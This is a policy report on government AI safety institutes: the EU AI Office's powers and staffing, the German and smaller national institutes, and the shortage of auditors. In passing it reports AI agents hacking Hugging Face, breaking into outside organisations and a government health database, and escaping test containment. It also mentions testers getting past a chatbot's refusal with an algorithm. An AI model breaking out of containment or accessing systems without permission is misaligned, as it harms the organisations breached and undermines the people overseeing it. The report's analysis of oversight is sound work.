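The government chose chemistry as the subject and can use the benchmark in its own evaluations. Scale has kept the questions private. The two sides signed their agreement in February 2025, so the first benchmark took 20 months, although the centre changed its name twice and its director several times in that period. A small centre can get a good deal of expert work from a partner like this, but it still needs its own chemists to judge whether the partner's questions measure anything dangerous.

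### The bill to put the centre into law

No act of Congress established the centre, so a president or commerce secretary can reshape it without congressional approval. On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, had support from both parties. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

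The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill, so even the doubled budget was not certain. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the centre's work. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much was necessary. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher budget but did not want the argument over the amount to endanger the bill.

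OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might have good reasons to want a capable government tester, such as access to classified knowledge about weapons. A developer might also prefer a friendly federal centre to a set of state regulators. Obernolte was working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

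The bill does not appear to have become law. In early December NIST was still using the name CAISSI, which came from the president's terminology, rather than the one in the bill. The centre's budget was still $10 million in November. For now it is about as easy to reorganise as the UK institute, and it has less money and no permanent director.

### New York starts its own

New York State has acted without waiting for Congress. Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reported that in November 2026 the state launched an AI research centre at Binghamton, part of the State University of New York, with a remit to test frontier systems independently. Local governments created both this centre and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance to do a job that most countries have given to a national body.

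A university can offer researchers more freedom to publish than a federal agency under pressure from the White House, and it has students to train. But the Binghamton centre is starting three years after the federal one and will compete for the same scarce specialists. It will also need access to unreleased models if it wants to test more than what is already on sale. The federal institute's links with the intelligence agencies probably helped it get that access, and the Binghamton centre lacks them.

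## Does the EU have enough experts to check AI models under its AI Act?

The EU's AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, has legal powers over developers that the UK and US institutes lack, but its safety unit has only about 40 people. They can question AI companies and read the answers, but they would probably struggle to test many frontier models in depth while also building legal cases against the developers.

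### What the Office can demand from developers

The Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with models advanced enough to pose "systemic risks" must also deal with large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

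The Office, acting for the Commission, can:

- require a company to hand over documents and information
- evaluate a model, either because the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying or to investigate systemic risks at EU level
- tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

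Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), contains the restrictions on sale. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

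The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that came into force on 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The UK institute has to negotiate for this kind of access.

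The same regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that a company has broken the Act. This is close to the power to stop a release that British MPs said their government lacked.

The Office could use these powers to carry out a real audit, but it would need lawyers as well as testers. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and can have outside lawyers and technical experts read most of the file. The Commission must also settle disputes about which passages are trade secrets. One contested case could keep a small team busy for a long time.

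### How the safety unit grew to about 40 people

The Commission decided to create the AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu. That May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. Around September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and hoped to add another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had more than 140 by the summer of 2026.

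Most of these people do not test models. The Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, including work on the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office also enforces some of the rules on labelling AI-generated content and on banned uses of AI.

The Office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in March and July 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Others came from Google and the UK institute. By August 2025 the UK institute had about 90 technical staff, roughly three times as many as the Office recruited in those two rounds.

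The senior posts took longer to fill. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations complained that the Office had neither a head of safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its set-up. It added that the US institute had hired a well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of safety in about the same time. Both EU posts were still vacant in September 2025. By the time enforcement started, more than two years after the Office opened, it had appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its adviser.

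Pay explains some of the delay. Recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low tax, which is good pay for a university job but far below what AI companies offer. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

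Published figures for the size of the safety unit differ slightly. Some time before August 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament (MEP) that the unit had more than 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Departures could explain the difference, or Virkkunen's figure may include people whom the lower figure leaves out.

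Three days after Stan's report, McNeil reported for the Associated Press that the Office was getting 38 more people. If they had all joined the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled in size. Yet in late September *The New York Times* still counted only about 40 people there, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 38 may have gone to other units or not yet arrived, or the Associated Press may have described the existing team as a new one.

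Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. That implies at least 20 people, but a former engineer who now drafts legal requests would count towards the total without being able to run a test. The Office's build-up dates are therefore approximate:

- **Decision to create it:** 24 January 2024
- **First technical hire:** probably 2024, from the recruitment rounds in March and July
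- **First published test of a model:** July 2025, jointly with the UK and Australia; none of its own confirmed
- **Latest known number of technical staff:** more than half of a safety unit of about 40

In December 2023, Donelan passed on to British MPs a forecast of two to three years. That was about right for the Office's legal powers, which took effect two years and eight months later.

### The call for 160 staff

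Eight think tanks working on AI safety and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the team to 160 people by 2030. The Czech website AI Founders summarised their open letter in September in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), but did not name the signatories or explain how they arrived at 160. Without that explanation, the figure is better evidence that outside experts think the team is much too small than that it needs 160 people.

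The letter asks for about 160 staff in the safety unit, which had 36. This is easy to confuse with the whole AI Office's target, which was also about 160 staff, by the end of 2025. Axel Voss, a German MEP, had argued in December 2024 for at least 200, but his figure covered both the compliance and safety units.

To reach 160 by the end of 2030, the team would have to add a little over two people a month. Assuming the safety unit started from nothing in June 2024, it has added about one and a half a month. At that rate, it would have roughly 110 by the end of 2030. The UK institute added nearly three a month while growing to 100 technical staff. So the target looks achievable, but probably not under the Office's current pay and hiring rules.

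AI Founders predicts that the Office will mostly respond to complaints with 36 people, and that it could check companies systematically with half of the 160. The first prediction is plausible. But the site also assumes that the 36 regulate all AI in the EU, including AI used in hospitals and recruitment, when national authorities handle most of that. The safety unit has fewer companies to deal with. By mid-September 2025, 27 had signed the Code of Practice, so the unit had little more than one member per signatory, although not all signatories make models that pose systemic risks.

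After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. Virkkunen's answer in Parliament, which was a reply to Müller and not to the letter, gives the Commission's view of its own capacity. Besides giving the staff numbers, Virkkunen said that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and access, though these new legal powers do not add anyone to carry out the tests. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission's digital department and that department's cyber security unit. Its help could be substantial for cyber tests, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos.

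CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risks. Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several MEPs. CERNAI's summary mentions no staffing target, so this letter may be separate from the appeal about staffing.

### Borrowing other people's experts

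The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them from a standing list created through an open call, appoint members of its own scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. Once the list exists, the Commission can choose experts from it without a new competition, which should be much faster than hiring staff.

Finding experts who are independent enough may be harder. Before appointing anyone, the Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise. These protections are sensible, but evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research got much of their experience by working with developers.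 The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but applying the test strictly could rule out many of the people best able to do the job.

The Office can also get advice from the scientific panel, whose 60 members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Most of them work in universities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, among them. The panel also has members from the US, Canada, China and the UK, so the Office can consult people it could not employ under its citizenship rule. But the members are advisers with other jobs, so they cannot replace the same number of testers.

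The panel can also start an investigation by voting, by simple majority, to send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The alert must identify the model's provider and give facts and reasons. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Office to request documents, evaluate the model or ask for changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives the provider more duties.

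The Commission had hoped to use these alerts much earlier. The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Office could not fully enforce them until a year later. The Commission planned to rely on the panel in the meantime, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before the Office could fully enforce the rules (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Recruiting part-time advisers was therefore slow too, even though the Commission did not have to match an AI company's salary.

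Developers of models with systemic risks must themselves assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft or tampering, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice also generally expects them to use outside evaluators. The AI Office can then check whether those evaluators were qualified and had enough access, instead of repeating every test. This saves staff time, but the Office still needs people who can recognise a bad evaluation.

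The Office also accepts online complaints from the public and confidential online tips from people who work with AI companies. A tip from an engineer could save a small team weeks of searching.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the Office expected companies to have already drafted their documents and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. Before August, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative.

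Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

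This question had become pressing in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The UK institute could not have sent such requests.

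On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Unnamed people familiar with the matter described the plan to investigate, which could still change.

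Even with 160 staff, the Commission might lack the legal authority to act in these cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Office therefore has no authority over the incidents, since both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market when they escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Office has little authority over models during pre-deployment testing.

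### Is the shortage of staff slowing enforcement?

According to Uuk's summary, *The New York Times* reported that enforcement was hampered by limited staff and money and by fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive. Voss called enforcement "not on the level" he wanted and thought the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. More testers would help with a backlog of evaluations, but they would not make commissioners more willing to fine an American company.

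The Office's caution so far is weak evidence of a staff shortage. When the Office checks whether a company is complying, the Act requires it to ask for information before evaluating a model, so a well-staffed office would also have started that way. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and investigations can extend that. Four months without a fine is not unusual for a new regulator. With 36 people in its safety unit, the Office still sent its first requests within three weeks.

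Evaluating the replies will be harder than sending the questions. If a company says that its test environment is secure, the Office needs staff who can judge whether the evidence supports this, and perhaps try to break out of the environment themselves. Even the UK institute, with more than 100 technical staff, failed to contain AI agents in one of its own tests. If the Commission finds the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it can order both companies to give it access to their models, and the safety unit would then have to test them or find independent experts who can.

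## How far have the smaller and newer institutes got?

Singapore has probably got furthest of the nine countries with smaller or newer institutes, because it has led much of the Network's joint testing. Japan and South Korea have also helped run tests. The clearest contributions from France and Canada are papers on how to test. Germany's institute opened only on 31 August 2026, and it is unclear whether Kenya has one.

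| Country | Decision or announcement | Known budget | First published test of a model | Most important output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Unconfirmed | By July 2025, jointly | Joint lead of the February 2025 test in several languages |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Unconfirmed | By July 2025, jointly | Test of data leaks by AI agents, with Singapore |
| Singapore | 2024 | S$50 million for its parent centre in 2022 | By July 2025, jointly | Lead of the joint test of agents on fraud and data leaks |
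| Canada | April 2024 | C$50 million for 2024–29 | By July 2025, jointly | Paper on which details of a test to publish |
| France | January 2025 | Unconfirmed | By July 2025, jointly | Paper on what evaluators with few resources should do first |
| India | January 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | November 2025 | Unconfirmed | By July 2025, jointly | Joint hacking tests with the UK and the EU |
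| Germany | 8 June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kenya | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By July 2025, jointly | Fraud tasks for the joint test of agents |

The date of the first technical hire and the latest number of technical staff are unconfirmed for all nine institutes. Some may employ good testers, but for now their output is the only guide to how far they have got.

For these countries, the date of the first published test shows only when they had begun to help with tests, which is much easier than running one alone. Nearly every member of the Network took part in the exercise published in July 2025, including Australia, which had not yet announced an institute. A country can take part without an institute because a ministry or a university can lend people to translate tasks and check answers.

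The two known budgets are also hard to compare. Canada's averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the UK institute gets, though CFG points out that it is stable for five years. Singapore's S$50 million (about US$37 million) was a grant to set up the Digital Trust Centre two years before the centre became a safety institute. CFG could not find out how much of the grant was left by 2024.

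### Units inside an existing agency

Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and Australia put one in its industry department. An existing agency can provide offices, lawyers and a payroll from the first day, and can lend staff. But the institute must follow the agency's hiring rules and compete with its other work.

Japan chose a modest role at first. In 2024 CFG described its evaluation work as focused on how to design and carry out evaluations. It has since become more active abroad. In June 2026 the government published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft calls for closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, and the government had models such as Claude Mythos in mind.

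Australia's institute is about a year old, so it is unsurprising that it has no confirmed test of its own. Australia had people who could work on hacking tests before the institute existed, and the institute may simply have taken them on.

### Research hosts

South Korea and Singapore built their institutes on research organisations. South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and opened it that November. A research organisation already employs engineers and publishes papers, so it should find testing easier than an ordinary ministry would. But it's further from ministers and the intelligence services, which may make it harder to get sensitive information or persuade anyone to act on its results.

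The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people took part, including researchers and engineers from both countries. The South Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The attendance figure is the closest thing to a staff count for either institute, but it is a poor guide because it combines both countries and leaves out an unknown number of staff who did not attend.

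By late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the related AI Verify Foundation had worked with Anthropic on red-teaming across languages and cultures, a subject the larger institutes had mostly neglected. *Safer together*, an article from the think tank The Future Society, cites this collaboration as an example of an institute working directly with a company. Singapore built on this work in the Network's joint tests.

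### Virtual institutes and research grants

In a virtual institute, each member organisation keeps its own staff, budget and management, so the government can start without passing a law or hiring anyone. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, explains that France's INESIA brings together four bodies with expertise in cyber security, digital research, technical testing and regulation. In May 2024, the French computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE announced a joint programme to evaluate AI, so INESIA had some experience to draw on when the government announced it in January 2025.

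The weakness of a virtual institute is that its testers still work for other organisations. If the cyber security agency has an emergency, its staff will probably return to their agency work. Before handing over an unreleased model, a developer also needs to know which organisation will hold it and who is responsible if it leaks.

India also chose a virtual institute, but it is outside the Network and has no confirmed output. Wählisch lists India's and Kenya's institutes among comparable ones but does not describe what either has done. The listing is weak evidence for Kenya's institute, which has no confirmed host, founding date or director.

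Governments can also pay outside researchers through grants, which quickly gives them access to the skills of people who would never join the civil service. The UK does this alongside its own testing. Canada, which has combined a small institute in its industry ministry with existing research bodies, is probably the closest of the nine to making research funding its main activity. Grants produce methods and papers, but they are much less useful when a company offers a new model for a week, because an academic with a two-year grant has no duty to set aside other work and test it.

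The institutes with a single host have led more tests than the virtual ones. This fits the idea that testing needs a permanent team, but nine countries are too few to prove it. France's institute is newer than the three Asian ones, and its member organisations may publish tests under their own names.

### Germany's late start

Germany endorsed the plan for a network of institutes in May 2024, then took more than two years to create its own institute. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had been potential members of the Network until September 2024, when the US announced that Kenya would be the final member.

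Wählisch writes that Germany's planned institute gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the country's financial system. The German government did not have access to Mythos at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Without access, it would have had to judge a threat to its banks largely from what Anthropic and foreign testers chose to tell it.

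On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to establish the institute, known as DE-AISI. Its job is to assess the capabilities and risks of advanced models, work with similar bodies abroad and help develop common standards. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that it will also examine laws for dealing with a crisis.

The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to Invest in Berlin. They formed the starting team from two existing agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which covers security, mainly against cyber attacks, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which covers the safety of the models. Pralle and colleagues report that by early August a ministry spokesperson had said the team was operational and in touch with the British and French institutes and the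 EU's AI Office. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

Germany opened its institute only twelve weeks after deciding to create it, because it began with people it already employed. Publishing a first test will be harder. The institute would do so in January 2027 at the UK's pace of seven months from decision to first published test, or in June 2027 at the US's slower pace.

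### Two regulators in a non-regulatory institute

The government has said that DE-AISI will not regulate, but both agencies that supply its first team are regulators. The BSI can enforce information security rules, and BNetzA recently became the main body for enforcing the AI Act in Germany.

Pralle and colleagues worry that this could discourage developers from voluntarily showing the institute unreleased models. A developer might fear that BNetzA would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take action. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep information about particular developers to itself.

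That would be sensible for a permanent institute with its own staff, but it is difficult for the present one, which is staffed by the agencies' employees. Someone who sees a company's confidential results at the institute will still know them when they return to work at BNetzA the next day. Germany could reduce the problem by moving people to the institute full time and barring them from enforcement work on companies they have tested.

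### What should the German institute cover?

The National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of cyber security. The government has since promised a second phase with more staff and a broader range of subjects. It wants the institute to study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and to share security findings with businesses and civil society. It hasn't specified the exact limits of the institute's remit.

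The digital industry association Bitkom wants to limit the institute to serious threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. In its June 2026 position paper, Bitkom also asks for one ministry to be clearly responsible, preferably the digital ministry, and warns against duplicating the work of the BSI and BNetzA. Wählisch says researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) take a much broader view and would include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, employment and policing.

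Some of those researchers had helped write an earlier plan for a German institute. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, one of the plan's developers, argues for a "roof" that connects standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, scientists and the two agencies. He opposes building "another centre" that adds to fragmentation.

For a small team, the narrow remit looks better, because few other German authorities can test a frontier model, while data protection, employment law and consumer rights are already covered. A broad institute would be more useful to a hospital or an employer, who will rarely need to know whether a model can design a pathogen. The narrow remit would still involve plenty of work, since outside proposals include biological and chemical weapons and loss of control as well as cyber attacks. Pralle and colleagues would also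 cover some specialised systems, such as models trained on genetic data that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. These might be too narrow to count as general-purpose models under the AI Act.

Developers want to know whether they are dealing with scientists or with a body that might later become a regulator, and some may wait until this is settled before sharing a model.

### Berlin for now

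The institute's first home is Berlin, but the government has not settled where it will go in the second phase. Several places want it:

- **Saarbrücken** has DFKI, the CISPA cyber security centre and two Max Planck Institutes, and the state government offered help with the rent.
- **Munich** has technology companies and a large research community.
- **Darmstadt** has engineering and cyber security expertise.
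- **Dresden** has support from some members of the federal parliament.
- **Bonn** has the BSI's headquarters.

Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because the institute will advise ministers at short notice and may handle classified material. They also expect recruiting to be easier there. The recruiting argument is weaker, because Saarbrücken already has many of the researchers Germany would want to hire, and they may not want to move. Splitting the institute between the two cities would satisfy more politicians, but it would also divide a team that is probably small.

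Wählisch thinks people are paying too much attention to the institute's location. He is more concerned about what happens after it finds something dangerous, because no rule yet settles which authority could demand a correction or when the public should be told. He would judge the institute by whether its work led a company to change a model or an authority to prevent an incident, rather than by the number of reports. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because companies seldom admit that a government tester made them change their plans.

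The institute's size, budget and legal form are also unsettled. Outside proposals for its funding range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly what the UK spends.

### Should a small state build its own testers?

Frontier models also affect countries that have no frontier developer. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A small government can prepare for such risks by building a full testing team, specialising in a few subjects or relying on other countries' tests.

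A full team gives a government the most control, because the government can choose its own questions and get an answer in a crisis without asking a foreign partner. Even EU members have good reason to want this. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act deals with risks to the EU market as a whole, while national security remains each country's responsibility. The AI Office might, for example, conclude that a model is acceptable for Europe without examining how exposed German banks are.

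The UK needed about £66 million a year and a group of unusually well-connected recruits to build its team. Most small states have neither, and a government that hires five people to cover every danger will have only one person for each. Even a full team would not be guaranteed access to unreleased models, since developers have little reason to negotiate separately with dozens of countries.

An institute with five staff can make better use of them by specialising. One institute could concentrate on responding to incidents and another on technical tests, and each would use the other's results. *Safer together* argues that this would also reduce competition for scarce experts. Singapore has partly specialised through its work on languages, and Kenya's fraud tasks suggest that a country can contribute useful local knowledge even without an institute.

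Under mutual recognition, members of the Network would accept one another's evaluations, so a developer would not have to go through the same test ten times. CSIS similarly argues that governments can achieve economies of scale by dividing up the research instead of each paying for the same work. The saving could be large, because preparing a test costs far more than running it on one more model.

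Cooperation saves time but also takes it. CSIS warned in 2024 that a growing number of international AI forums were competing for the attention of a small group of government experts. A country with 100 testers can send four to a meeting and carry on working, but a country with five would have only one left to do the testing.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed going beyond the Network. Finland is represented in the Network only through the EU, and Norway, which is outside the EU, has no seat.

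*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models reach dangerous levels of capability. This wording is more cautious than the descriptions in newspapers and newsletters, which have called the proposal a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. The document doesn't say whether the institution would employ testers, who would pay for it or how it would get access to models. "Verification" could mean sending in inspectors or agreeing on a form for national institutes to fill in.

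The call also makes two requests that are more immediate. It asks companies to accept compulsory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outsiders to assess the risks, and it asks governments to make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. The second request would matter most to a small state, and governments could act on it without waiting for the UN.

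Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the call by its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The UK, the US, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the original list. So half of the Network's members supported the call, but the two with the most testing experience had not signed.

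American opposition is the largest obstacle. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that discussions about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Uuk reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite this opposition. Without the US, a new institution could still publish standards and test open models, but it would struggle to get access to unreleased ones because most of the leading developers are American.

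*Safer together* considers whether an intergovernmental organisation should run the Network's secretariat. It finds that such an organisation could include countries without institutes and share the costs fairly, for example in proportion to GDP. But it might react slowly, lose its focus on frontier risks while balancing national interests, and make it harder for companies to share models. A new UN institution would have similar advantages, but these concerns would apply at least as strongly, because it would need to negotiate with far more governments than the Network's ten members.

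On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries, including Finland, Norway, France, Japan, Canada and the UK, signed a more modest plan in Paris with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the Network a role in making test methods and results easier for other countries to compare and use. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold testing tools and results.

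This is more practical than founding a new institution, since the Network already has members, methods and experience with joint tests. It is also weaker, because developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a country without access to unreleased models gains no clear right to it. The US, Google and Meta did not sign.

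### Secrecy, languages and dependence

Pooling works worst for the most dangerous subjects. A test on biological weapons may contain information that would help someone make such a weapon. Even harmless test questions become less useful as more people see them. The Paris repository will leave out sensitive findings for good reasons, but a small state that relies on it would learn least about its main concerns.

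Institutes could share their conclusions and keep the tasks secret. The receiving government would then have to trust a result it couldn't check. Close allies with a long history of sharing intelligence may accept this. It is much less attractive for Kenya, or for any country that suspects a larger partner of protecting its own companies.

The need to test models in local languages is a better reason for institutes to share the work than to avoid it. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, which a test written in English would miss. No single institute can employ fluent testers for every language, but members of the Network can divide the translation and checking, as they did in the July 2025 exercise. Each country still needs some of its own people for this work, because AI models proved unreliable at marking the answers.

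Dependence on larger states is the most serious objection. *Safer together* warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if a political dispute ended the cooperation. The UK institute temporarily lost access to new American models, which shows that this could happen even to a close US ally. Any country relying on British tests of those models would have had to wait too. Pralle and colleagues say that until Germany builds its own capacity, its ability to anticipate frontier risks will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

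An international institution would spread this dependence across more governments, but wouldn't remove it as long as a few countries controlled access to the models. *Safer together* also suggests regional institutes, citing the EU as an example and naming the African Union and the south-east Asian group ASEAN as possible partners. Neighbouring countries may find it easier to agree on languages and priorities, but the EU's power to demand information from a developer would be harder to copy.

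Most small states would probably do best to share most tests and keep a few good testers at home. Wählisch suggests that the German institute could advise other authorities on how to challenge assessments from companies and foreign institutes. A team of five or ten people could do this if they practised regularly. They could use the UK's free software to repeat published tests on open-weight models, which they can test without the developer's permission. The team would still need partners to test the newest closed systems, but it would be much better at judging what those partners told it.

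## Why is it hard to recruit and keep qualified auditors?

Few people can check a frontier model properly, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. Slow hiring, residence rules and limits on pay also deter some people who would otherwise take a government job. The UK has found ways around several of these obstacles, though some of its best-known recruits stayed only about two years. To test every frontier release, a single body would need between 50 and 60 technical staff, and auditing the companies would take more.

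### What an auditor has to know

Nobody has all the skills for an audit, so the work needs a team. Brundage and colleagues say an audit requires, at minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They would let an organisation that lacks some of this expertise subcontract, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

Much of the daily work is software engineering. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) was for someone who could write production-quality code quickly in Python or a similar language and run systems on a cloud service. People who test models also need to understand how developers train and prompt them, or they will mistake a bad test set-up for a weak model.

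Cyber security involves two jobs. Testers build hacking challenges and simulated networks, while security engineers protect the companies' models and stop AI agents from getting out of the test environment. The July advertisement was for a security engineer. It required good engineering and the habit of thinking like an attacker, but not a career in security, and the institute expected the new recruit to learn the rest on the job. This is a sensible way to widen a small pool of candidates, but the work leaves little room for error. Nine days after the advertisement closed, agents went beyond the limits of one of the institute's tests.

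Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would work. The Star describes a session in spring 2026 in which four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. An engineer can get past a refusal this way but may not be able to tell whether the resulting recipe is dangerous or nonsense.

Testers also need to know statistics, because expensive tests produce small samples. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, for example, and reporting that as a 30% success rate without an uncertainty range would mislead a minister.

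The team also has to know how to audit, which means deciding in advance what would count as enough evidence, tracing a company's claim back to its records, and documenting the work so that another auditor could repeat it. Auditors should let the company correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusion. AI researchers rarely learn these skills, and the accountants who do would struggle to interpret a record of a training run.

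Someone has to coordinate these specialists. In *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), the AI Security Institute advertised for a manager who could turn a vague research question into a plan. The manager did not have to be a machine learning researcher, but had to understand the work well enough to challenge people who were.

### No recognised qualification

There is still no recognised qualification for auditing frontier AI. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme with several tiers and extra endorsements for specialities, but nobody appears to have started one.

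*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify the auditor's role, and about two-thirds presented concepts or proposals. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors under the US regulator's certification scheme must complete training in a named quality standard.

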